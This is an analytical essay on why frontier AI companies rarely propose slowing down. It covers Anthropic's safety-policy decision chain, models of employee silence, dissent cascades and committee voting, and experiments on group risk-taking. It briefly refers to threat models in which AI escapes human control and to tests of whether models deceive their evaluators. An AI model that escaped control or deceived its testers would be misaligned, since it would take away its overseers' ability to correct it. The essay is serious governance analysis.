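# Why AI companies are reluctant to discuss superintelligence risk or propose slowing down: incentives inside the labs

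## The question, and how an AI company decides

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, in some accounts for all of humanity, yet their companies have kept building it. Until the middle of 2026, the companies seldom proposed slowing down. Competition and money are obvious reasons. Other reasons may lie in how people behave inside organisations, including what they will say in front of a manager, who joins and leaves, and how a committee turns private doubts into a decision.

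Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* dates the estimate to September 2025. Ghaffary gives a figure of up to 20% for Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote about the risk that same month, three days after OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. He gave no number, but said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly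 at maximum speed for much longer.

The figures measure different things. Hubinger's is for everyone dying by about 2036, while Amodei's is for an unspecified bad outcome, and neither man published a method with his figure. Critics have long seen such warnings as advertising for the product, or as a bid for regulation that suits the market leaders. But even a tenth of each estimate would be a higher risk than anyone would accept from an airline.

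From mid-2026 the companies and their staff spoke far more openly. In July, more than 1,000 employees signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that in September key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning. The reluctance is therefore a matter of degree and has changed over time, so an accurate description of it in 2024 may no longer hold in autumn 2026.

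### Superintelligence risk and slowing down

Superintelligence risk is the risk that AI systems far more capable than people escape human control or cause irreversible catastrophe. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned of this for many years, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and does not know how to do so safely. The companies' own documents usually cover a wider range of risks. Anthropic's use of "catastrophic risk", for instance, also includes chemical and biological weapons that a person makes with a model's help.

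"Slowing down" means any deliberate delay in training or releasing more capable models, and people use the phrase for very different things. A company can withhold a finished model from the public while its own staff keep using it. It can also delay training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Or companies can agree to slow the improvement of all their models, which is roughly what Amodei argued for in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

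The most drastic form of slowing down is a halt to AI research and development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that the field needed to slow down enough to get through the present stretch safely. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, gain time, and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Both favour slowing down, so a survey that asks lab staff whether they favour it too, without specifying a form, will not distinguish between these two positions.

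### From the research team to the board

A safety framework is a company's published rules linking measured model capabilities to required safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto.

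Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and its decision process is the easiest to follow. The 34% applies to an earlier version, because Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February, after Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. OpenAI's framework was less settled, as the company was rewriting it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The procedure described below is from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

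When a research team wants to put a new model to use, any member can object to colleagues or managers. Members can also file a report, anonymously if they prefer, with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, or with an executive who does not answer to that officer. Anthropic promises to protect people who report from retaliation. But the channel is for breaches of the policy, so a researcher who thinks the model is too dangerous even though everybody has followed the rules has no breach to report. The route for informal questions that Anthropic (2026) made public in March is also limited to possible violations. Nobody at this level has formal power to stop the work.

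Next, safety evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it deceives the people testing it. In-house experts then write up the results in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They invite criticism of the draft from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. An evaluator can write that the risk is high, but has no further authority once that judgement and the criticism go to people higher up in the company.

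The reports are not timed to model releases. When Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, it gives itself 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so outsiders may learn of those risks when the model is already in use. Anthropic does conduct a review before internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on that review.

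At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group takes part in the safety review, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). Anthropic's policy gives that role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" and is the first in the chain who can refuse. Among the twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail.

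The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the Risk Report with the feedback, and together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the plans that depend on it. The policy has no provision for disagreement between them.

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, ordinarily learn of the decision after it is made. The board can overrule the chief executive, as in any company, but this procedure does not ordinarily require it to vote. Both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report, however, if the case for going ahead rests largely on what Anthropic calls marginal risk. This is the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. The trust can also demand a review by outsiders, who may publish their criticism but cannot halt anything.

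Two people can ordinarily stop a model, two bodies above them could intervene, and everyone else can only object. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In version 3.4, Anthropic firmly commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research itself. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Elsewhere Anthropic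 says that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

This changes who bears the burden of proof. Under the first version, people who wanted to continue work had to show that the safeguards were ready. Now, outside the two special cases, the executives weigh risk against benefit, and in practice anyone who wants to halt work has to persuade them.

### Four explanations

Suppose, then, that many people along this chain are worried and the company goes ahead. Four quite different things could be happening.

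Worried employees may keep quiet. Employee silence means withholding a concern about work from people who could act on it. A stronger form is preference falsification, where someone publicly states a view that differs from their private one because they expect honesty to harm them. Often the harm they fear is to their reputation. They want colleagues to think them competent or loyal, regardless of which decision is right. When many people do this at once, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately doubt a course of action but wrongly believe that the others support it.

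When employees do object, evaluators may record the objection and executives may read it, but the plan still goes through unchanged. Some worries are also hard to raise in a review of current models. Anthropic argued in its August Risk Report that the expected harm from known misalignment in the models it covered was low. A researcher could agree with that and still expect disaster from models two or three generations later, but the review has no natural place to record that concern.

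The third possibility is selection, in which the average view in a company changes because of who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind or keeping quiet. If worried people refuse offers, fail to get them or resign, those who remain will be less worried than the field as a whole. Selection can also have the opposite effect. According to Amodei, many recruits came to Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so the company may attract people who are more worried than average but still willing to build what worries them.

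Finally, the members may sincerely judge that going ahead is best. Some think the risk is small. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown, TVW reported. Others think the risk is large but accept the race argument, the claim that a company that slows down alone hands the lead to less careful rivals and so makes the world no safer. Anthropic says it dropped the old commitment because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the same argument to countries in September 2026, saying that America could not pause because China would not. Amodei favors going ahead because he does not want authoritarian states to get there first, expects great benefits, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small.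 He adds that Anthropic would stop if he concluded that AI could not be built safely.

Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What staff would tell an anonymous survey | What the records of a decision would hold | What would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Much more worry than they voice at work | Few objections | Safer ways to speak, or proof of how many colleagues agree |
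| Lost in procedure | About as much worry as they voice at work | Clear objections with no effect | A different decision rule or burden of proof, with the same people |
| Selection | Less worry than people who left or refused to join | Few objections | Hiring and keeping different people |
| Sincere judgement: the race argument | High worry, along with support for going ahead | Objections, answered by pointing to rivals | Good evidence that rivals will slow down too |
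| Sincere judgement: the risk is small | Little worry | Few objections | New evidence of danger |

The explanations in the table can all be true of one company, or even of one meeting, and some are hard to tell apart. Selection and a sincere belief that the risk is small look almost the same from inside the company, so only people who left or refused to join can distinguish them. Meeting minutes also don't show whether employees who raised no concerns had none or kept them to themselves, so anonymous answers are better evidence on this point than any official record.

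The race argument, that a company can't slow down while close rivals keep going, is the hardest to assess. People who believe it will make it, but so will people who want a respectable reason to keep a well-paid job. Asking them won't reveal their motives. Their conduct might, in the rare cases when the argument no longer applies because their company has a clear lead or its rivals have begun to slow. The decisions of 2026 offer a first look at what companies do then.

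The remedies differ as well. An anonymous channel may help a lot when people are afraid to speak, but it can't help when a chief executive has heard every objection and believes that stopping would leave AI development to someone worse.

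## Models of how cautious people can make an incautious group

A committee can approve a launch that every member thinks is too dangerous, even if no one lies. Economists and sociologists have described several ways this can happen, mostly with riots, hospitals, revolutions or investment committees in mind. The models below show how little it takes, and under which assumptions. None of them comes with data from an AI company, so they can't show how often worried people at a lab approve something they shouldn't.

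### Who objects first

Suppose several researchers have noticed the same flaw in a safety evaluation. A report from any one of them would be enough, and everyone would benefit from it, but whoever reports the flaw faces a personal downside, such as an awkward meeting or the loss of a manager's goodwill. Each researcher would rather report the flaw than see it go unreported, but would most like a colleague to report it. Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

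Suppose each member gains b if anyone objects, and a member who objects loses c, which is smaller than b. The n members decide at the same time, without talking first. One member could object while the rest rely on her, but they have no way to know who that will be. Most analysis therefore looks at the solution in which each member decides partly by chance, with the same probability of objecting.

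A member will only do that if speaking and keeping quiet are equally good. Speaking brings b − c for certain. Keeping quiet brings b, unless all n − 1 colleagues keep quiet too, in which case it brings nothing. If each member stays silent with probability q, the two options are equal when

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody at all objects with probability q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost of objecting is 30% of the benefit, the formulas give these results:

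| Members who know of the flaw | Chance that a given member objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 30% |

As a group grows, each member becomes so much less likely to speak that the chance of everyone staying silent rises. Diekmann also showed that members' expected gain is no greater than what each could guarantee by always speaking, so a person who knows about the flaw is no better off when nine colleagues know about it too.

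Experiments support only half of this. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but cases where nobody volunteered became rarer, contrary to the theory. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern in the experimental literature generally. In *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), which covered groups from three to about a hundred people who played only once, the effect of group size on individual volunteering was not consistently positive or negative.

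The likely reason is that people differ. Goeree and colleagues found that large groups usually contained some people who always volunteered and others who never did, as Guha (2020) recounts in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*. Guha's own explanation is that some people plan for the worst case, which here is that nobody else will speak. In her model, if a tenth of people are like this, a group of ten is certain to have a volunteer, because the model assumes that exactly one of the ten is such a person. If a company draws its ten at random, the chance of getting at least one is about 65%.

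Small groups may also do worse than theory predicts. Guha cites an experiment by Healy and Pate in which volunteering cost a quarter of the benefit. Theory predicts that 75% of people in pairs will volunteer at that cost, but only 51% did. In groups of six, 26% volunteered, which was close to the prediction. If the players chose independently, no one volunteered in about 24% of the pairs and 17% of the groups of six. A company therefore can't count on a small, elite review team to solve this problem.

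High stakes make it harder to explain silence about superintelligence risk this way. If a researcher thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad for her as objecting, c/b is 0.001, and a group of ten would all stay silent less than once in 2,000 cases. But this assumes that an objection would work. If she thinks it has one chance in 300 of changing anything, the expected benefit falls 300-fold and c/b returns to 0.3. Below one chance in 1,000, she would stay silent even if she were the only person who knew. When the stakes are this high, a belief that objecting is futile explains silence far better than the hope that a colleague will object.

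Colleagues can also talk to one another. Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational member should do only in the version of the game where members can communicate freely, and researchers who share an office can agree on who will write the email. The dilemma therefore fits best where people can't easily talk, for instance when a company keeps its teams apart for security reasons.

### Who speaks next

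In most companies a single objection won't stop a launch, and people watch to see who else speaks. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose that among ten worried employees, the first will speak regardless, the second after one colleague has spoken, the third after two, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second employee waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first employee speaks, because one voice isn't enough for anyone else.

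The average threshold in the two groups is almost the same, but an outsider who counted voices would conclude that everyone in one group was alarmed and almost no one in the other. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) retells Granovetter's original hundred-person version and adds a more extreme case, in which a group whose members badly want to act never does, because each would join in as soon as one other person had but nobody is willing to be first.

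The economist Timur Kuran applied thresholds to preference falsification to explain why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union were such a surprise. The teaching site Living Economics defines his "threshold sequence" as a ranking of people by how many others each must see dissenting before they dissent openly themselves. Since nobody can see the sequence, not even the dissidents know how close they are to a cascade.

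The sudden openness of lab employees in 2026, including the July petition, looks like such a cascade, but it would look much the same if new evidence of danger had reached everyone at once. The number of signatures can't show which happened. The order in which people signed might, because a cascade should start with those who have the least to lose.

In Granovetter's model, people unrealistically know their exact thresholds and never speak early by mistake. When Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act against their thresholds, with an average error rate of 3% in one version, much of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone who spoke out of turn could fill a gap in the sequence and keep the cascade going. They also found that chance can start a cascade in a group with too few natural instigators, and that these effects grow with the size of the group. A cascade should therefore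 be less fragile in a lab with thousands of employees than in a team of ten, provided that the employees can see one another. Granovetter pointed out that a cascade can die when the people who would have moved next have no contact with those who moved first.

An anonymous poll can counter pluralistic ignorance by revealing how many colleagues agree. It doesn't solve the problem of people who already know that others agree but keep quiet because they don't want to appear on a short list. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) models this second problem. In the model, having one's name published harms a signer less as the list gets longer. An administrator collects signatures in private and publishes them only if enough people sign.

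The gain comes from removing the risk of signing early and standing almost alone. In Cashman's numerical example, the gain is small. People join an open letter once conditions reach 0.643 on the model's scale of favourability, and join the conditional version at 0.618. His result also requires a core of people who will sign whatever happens, and a publication threshold low enough to reach but high enough to protect those who join. The scheme won't get started without that core, or if nobody trusts the administrator.

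Supporting a colleague who reports a problem can be harder than being the first to report it. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models British hospitals in which one person reports a problem and colleagues decide whether to support the report. Management sees what share of them supported it, then accepts or rejects the report. A colleague who gives evidence exposes her own conduct to scrutiny, which she could avoid by staying silent. If management then rejects the report, she has also visibly supported the losing side.

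Colleagues in this model support a report only if the problem seems serious enough, and that threshold rises with each of these costs and with the share of colleagues whose support management requires. If that share is s, each colleague multiplies the net advantage of having stayed silent when a report fails by s/(1 − s). The multiplier is one when half must back the report and four when 80% must, so a management that demands near-unanimity makes each supporter much harder to find. Protecting the whistleblower's job doesn't change any of this, and Ercole concludes that it can produce more reports without management accepting a larger share of them.

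Some of this carries over to AI companies. An engineer who helped run a rushed evaluation would incriminate herself by confirming that it was rushed. But a researcher who says models two generations from now will be uncontrollable isn't accusing anyone of misconduct, so self-incrimination can't explain why colleagues who agree don't say so. They would still have ordinary reasons to stay quiet, such as the time it takes to speak up and the wish to avoid backing a cause they expect to fail.

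### How many objections it takes

How a committee counts objections can matter as much as how its members feel. Suppose five people have to decide on a launch and all five privately doubt it, but each says so with probability 0.4, independently of the others. If three objections are needed to stop the launch, it goes ahead 68% of the time. If one is enough, it goes ahead 8% of the time. If a secret ballot raises each person's chance of objecting to 0.9, the launch goes ahead only 1% of the time, even when three objections are needed to stop it.

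Shifting the burden of proof has a similar effect. The calculation so far treats silence as consent. If the launch instead needs three of the five to vote for it, and the doubters who would have kept quiet vote yes half the time, it passes 16% of the time, down from 68%. Some people who would never have objected will also decline to sign an approval.

The assumption that the five members decide independently whether to speak is generous. If an intimidating chair silences either all of them or none, and they speak on 40% of occasions, the launch goes ahead 60% of the time, however many objections the rule requires to stop it. Each member's chance of speaking also changes with the rule. If one objection is enough, members can leave it to each other, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If three are needed, a member may see no point in being the only one to object.

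*Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024) studies both temptations together. In its simplest example, two people may each learn that a project is worthwhile and then decide whether to put effort into it. If both do, the project succeeds. If only one does, it succeeds with probability q. One person's effort therefore adds 1 − q to the chance of success if the other person is working, and q if the other isn't.

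In the case of a launch, the two people are researchers who may each have found evidence of a serious danger, and the work is objecting. Suppose that the harm a researcher suffers by objecting is half as large as the benefit to her of stopping the launch. With q at 0.9, one objection nearly always works. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that her colleague has also found the evidence and will object, her own objection adds 0.66 to the chance of stopping the launch, so she speaks. If she puts that chance at 80%, her objection adds only 0.26, and she leaves it to her colleague. With q at 0.1, her objection adds 0.34 in the first case and 0.74 in the second, so she speaks only when she is fairly sure that her colleague will too.

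Basak and colleagues extend this to committees. Varied sources of information give members more reason to cast a burdensome vote correctly when the rule requires only a few votes, but less reason when it requires many. A lab that gives any one reviewer a veto would therefore benefit from reviewers with different kinds of expertise. A lab that requires a majority to stop a launch should worry more about whether reviewers have seen the same evidence.

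Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses neither rule, since the two executives who decide can proceed no matter how many staff object. Counting rules matter there only if the executives privately treat several objections as more serious than one, which they probably do.

### The wish to look competent

One risk of objecting is damage to one's reputation, and economists have modelled where that risk comes from. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys this work, including a 2001 paper by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen. In their model, experts with independent evidence speak in turn and care only about how able they will seem once the truth is known, so they may withhold what they have seen.

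Suppose an AI model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each expert's evidence is right 70% of the time. Two experts have said the model is safe. A third has evidence that it is dangerous, but given what the first two said, she should still think there is a 70% chance that it is safe. If she wants to be right, she will say "safe", and the group will never learn of her evidence. The same will happen with a fourth or fifth expert who also finds evidence of danger. According to Valsecchi, a better speaking order helps only up to a point. The survey also covers a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which able experts all see the same thing. In that model, agreeing with an earlier speaker makes a person look able, and being wrong is less embarrassing when others are wrong too.

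In a 2007 model by Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, committee members exchange information in private and then vote. Able members see the truth and the others do no better than a coin toss, but none of them know which kind they are. If a committee has two members, each with an even chance of being able, an outsider who learns that they agreed should raise that chance to 60% for each, because able members always agree with one another. Learning that they disagreed should lower it to 33%. Members who care about their reputation therefore have good reason to appear united in public, even if they disagreed in private. Valsecchi adds that the final decision may be distorted too.

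Visser and Swank found that concern for reputation makes the unconventional option more attractive to a committee. A committee should depart from the expected course only when its members' evidence agrees, so a departure makes them look well informed. Members who care about their reputations may therefore depart from it even when their evidence is mixed.

Whether this favours launching or pausing depends on what the audience expects. Investors expect an AI company to release models, so by this logic a committee could gain standing with them by making the unconventional choice to pause. Safety researchers who had just read an alarming evaluation would expect a delay, so to them launching would look like the bold decision of people who must know something. The model doesn't specify which audience a committee will try to impress. For staff whose next job depends on other labs, it is probably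 the one that expects releases.

Making the proceedings public doesn't reliably help. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) summarises a 2005 paper by Andrea Prat in which an adviser whose actions are visible does whatever an able person would be expected to do. Such an adviser would express optimism at a company where brilliant engineers are supposed to be optimists, but could just as well exaggerate the danger in a safety team that admires people who spot dangers early.

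Gilat Levy's 2007 model shows that opaque procedures can push members towards existing biases (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025, *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*). In Levy's paper, these include the bias in the voting rule itself. Secret votes tend to favour a launch if a company needs a large majority to halt it, and delay if it needs a large majority to go ahead. The hopeful figure for the secret ballot above therefore needs qualifying, because it is based on the assumption that secrecy changes only how frank people are.

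Several recent models predict that advisers who worry about their careers will be too cautious. Lukyanov and colleagues observe that a failed project is recorded under somebody's name, while nobody sees the value of a project that was never proposed. In their model, a success raises an adviser's reputation, a failure lowers it, and safe advice leaves it unchanged.

In one case, half of all advisers are able, able advisers get far better evidence than the others, and an adviser recommends a project when her evidence is in the more favourable half of its range. Under the model's formulas, her reputation starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.56 after a success or 0.40 after a failure. If a project is equally likely to succeed or fail, the average is 0.48, so recommending it would lower her reputation on average. She therefore waits for better odds, even though the company might want the project.

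Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, find that eminent advisers can be the most cautious of all. An adviser in their model recommends the risky option when her confidence exceeds

loss from failure / (gain from success + bonus for success + loss from failure).

If a failure would damage her reputation three times as much as a success would improve it, and there is no bonus, she needs to be 75% confident. A bonus worth twice the reputational gain lowers that to 50%. The confidence she needs rises with her standing if the damage from a failure grows faster than the benefit of a success. Otherwise, it can fall as her standing rises.

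These models probably don't describe AI companies. If they did, it would be puzzling that the labs launch so much. In the models, the harm from acting is easier to see than the harm from waiting, and at the labs the reverse is true. When a lab delays a model and a rival ships first, everybody can see what the lab lost. Nobody can see the harm that a delay prevented, and the harm from a launch may come years later, from a model that many teams and several companies helped to make possible. Under those conditions, the same reasoning implies too much boldness. The result also depends on whether advisers know their own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues point to a 2015 model by Chen in which advisers do know it and can take too many risks.

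A chatbot that embarrasses the company next week leaves a record of who was involved, so one would expect staff to be more careful about ordinary product failures than about remote catastrophes. Employees who hold shares also have an incentive similar to Lukyanov and Vlasova's bonus for success.

Those shares are a conflict of interest, and Lukyanov and Salakhov ask how much the public should know about such conflicts. In their model, each expert on a panel has private evidence and a leaning towards one conclusion. An expert gains reputation by following the evidence when it goes against her leaning, and the size of that gain depends on what the public knows. For large panels in which nearly everyone follows their leaning, the gain is four times as large when the public knows no one's leaning as when it knows everyone's, and five times as large when it knows only how many experts lean each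 way. Naming each expert's leaning produces the smallest gain because the public then excuses experts who did what their interests suggested.

In the model, experts are equally likely to lean either way, and in most of the results the truth eventually comes out. Neither condition fits a panel of lab employees judging superintelligence risk. If all of them own shares, publishing how many do reveals the same information as publishing their names, so neither has an advantage over the other.

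### When ruin costs the company the same either way

Even if everyone on a committee speaks freely, the company might still take the risk if its interests differ from theirs. One argument is that a company can't lose more than its entire value. Bankruptcy and human extinction both reduce that value to zero, so a purely financial actor should be indifferent between them.

Suppose a lab can race ahead, with a 10% chance that everyone dies, or go slowly, with a 20% chance of bankruptcy. In all other cases the company ends up worth the same amount. On average, racing preserves 90% of the company's value and going slowly preserves 80%. A manager who maximises the company's expected value will race, though almost anybody else would regard a 20% chance of bankruptcy as trivial next to a 10% chance of extinction.

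The argument holds for the company's accounts but not for its owners. An investor with 2% of her wealth in the lab loses that 2% if the lab goes bankrupt, and everything if humanity dies out. In the example, her expected loss is 10% of her wealth if the lab races and 0.4% if it goes slowly, so she would prefer the slow option even if she cared about no one else. Executives and employees would die too, and most of them value their lives more than their shares.

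The race argument brings much of the problem back. If rivals will race anyway, and account for nine of the ten percentage points of extinction risk, this lab can remove only one by slowing down. Anyone with more than about 5.5% of their wealth in the lab then does better financially if it races. That probably includes most founders and many employees who have received shares. Without rivals, going slowly is better for anyone with less than half their wealth in the lab. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption about competitors, as it does in Anthropic's rule on marginal risk.

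This argument is more convincing for smaller disasters. A company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs twice its value or 100 times its value. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It applies most clearly to accidents large enough to bankrupt the company but small enough to leave its investors' other wealth intact, a range that excludes extinction.

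A company also acts only through people, so something has to make employees act in its interest when they would personally choose otherwise. High pay could do this, as could the selection of employees or dividing up information so that few of them see the whole risk. Nobody has to plan any of this. Employees who accept the race argument may also want the company to survive for reasons that have little to do with money.

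### If any one member could block

Many of these models make a single veto look attractive. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the opposite worry, that one person can go ahead without the others. In its model, several well-meaning people can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each does so if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. The step is therefore taken if the most optimistic person favours it, even if the others are right to think it harmful. The more people who can act, the more often the step is taken by mistake.

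A veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member decides. Suppose the committee of five is considering a safe launch, and each member has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous and objecting. If one objection is enough to block the launch, the committee blocks it 41% of the time. If three are needed, that falls to just under 1%.

The better rule depends on how much harm each error does. Assume that one launch in ten is dangerous, that all five members doubt a dangerous launch, and that each voices the doubt with probability 0.4, as before. The single veto is then better if a dangerous launch does more than about six times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. If only one launch in a hundred is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 66 times. The harm from a possible extinction would easily exceed either threshold, but the harm from a chatbot's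 poor tax advice would not. A company that let anyone block any launch would also soon stop listening to objectors.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position talk to each other before acting, allow for the possibility that they are the outlier, or defer to the group. This is sensible advice if members are honest and unafraid, but in a committee where people already keep quiet to look competent, a norm of deferring to the group gives them another reason not to speak up.

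The unilateralist's curse applies in its original form between companies, because any one of them can release a model without the others' consent. If five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the same kind of dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If one lab improves its internal procedures enough that it never makes this mistake, the chance falls to 34%.

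## Experiments on risk and dissent in groups

The committee calculations above treat each member's opinion as fixed and cover only whether she voices it. Discussion also changes opinions, and psychologists have studied how since the early 1960s, when most people assumed that groups were more cautious than individuals.

### The risky shift

Stoner (1961), in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, tested that assumption on management students for a master's thesis at MIT. He used the choice-dilemma questionnaire, twelve short stories in which someone must choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a better outcome if it succeeds. In one story, an electrical engineer with a secure job and a modest salary could move to a new company that pays more but may not survive. Participants mark the lowest chance of the company's survival at which they would advise him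 to move: one, three, five, seven or nine in ten, or not at all. A lower number means more willingness to take risks.

Each student first answered alone. The groups then discussed the stories and agreed on answers, which Stoner compared with the average of the members' earlier ones. If five members had said 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9, their average would be 5.8, so a group that settled on 5 would have moved towards risk. The groups usually moved in that direction, to general surprise.

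Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem found the same thing in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962). People's private answers after the discussion had also become riskier, so they had done more than go along with the group to reach agreement. The change was still there two to six weeks later, while people who had no discussion didn't change.

*Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (Wallach, Kogan and Bem, 1963) used real money because participants lose nothing when an imaginary engineer makes a bad decision. The researchers paid 336 Colorado students, in groups of three, to answer questions from old college entrance exams. Harder questions paid more, up to $1.50 each, but every level of difficulty was worth 15 cents on average, so choosing a harder question only meant taking more risk. All the students chose alone for the first five questions,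 and the researchers varied the procedure for the next five.

Men who kept choosing alone moved 2.4 percentage points towards harder questions, while men who had to agree on a difficulty level with two others, but still answered and earned individually, moved 5.6 points. The difference is modest and statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance.

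The results were more striking when one man's answer determined all three men's earnings. When each man chose the difficulty privately, knowing he might have to answer for everyone, he became more cautious by 1.6 points. When the three discussed the choice first, they moved strongly towards risk. Wallach and colleagues suggested that discussion spreads responsibility, so a man who fails the group can console himself that the group made the decision. Women mostly showed no shift, except when the group picked its own representative.

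This suggests that an executive who decides alone on behalf of others may be more careful than one who carries out a plan the whole leadership has discussed and agreed on.

### From risk to polarisation

Diffusion of responsibility can't be the full explanation, because some discussions make groups more cautious. In another dilemma, a married man with two children, a secure but poorly paid job and no savings considers selling his life insurance to buy a speculative stock. Most people would advise him against it unless the odds were very good, and after discussing the dilemma as a group, they want even better odds.

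In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni proposed a more general rule, called group polarisation, that discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already lean. They tested it on questions unrelated to risk. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, lists the results on a scale from −3 to +3. French students' average view of President de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18 after discussion, and their view of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09.

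The rule also explains an apparent cultural difference. American groups became bolder after discussion and Taiwanese groups more cautious, but Chicago Booth's *Polarization* notes that the Americans had favored risk from the start and the Taiwanese had favored caution. The exam experiment fits too, since the men's first choices were questions that about 70% of people got wrong. The finding that groups are riskier was true mainly of the questions researchers happened to ask.

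One explanation of polarisation is that people hear new arguments. Suppose each of five employees knows three reasons to launch a model and two reasons not to. If the reasons against are the same for everyone and the reasons for are all different, the group has fifteen reasons to launch and two to wait. After a frank discussion, all five will be more in favour. They will have responded sensibly to what they heard, but a group that leans one way tends to know more arguments on that side.

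The other explanation is social comparison. People like to hold the views their group admires, and to hold them at least as firmly as others do. Someone who thought of herself as bold discovers that her colleagues are just as bold, so she takes a slightly bolder position. Learning where the others stand is enough to cause this shift, even if she hears no new arguments.

Psychologists argued for years about whether groups become more extreme because members hear persuasive arguments or because they compare themselves with one another. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defended the view that arguments alone were enough. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments concluded that both processes contributed and that arguments usually had the larger effect. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often people stated their own view and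 how often they heard others', and found that repeating a view also made people more extreme, especially in groups whose members borrowed one another's arguments.

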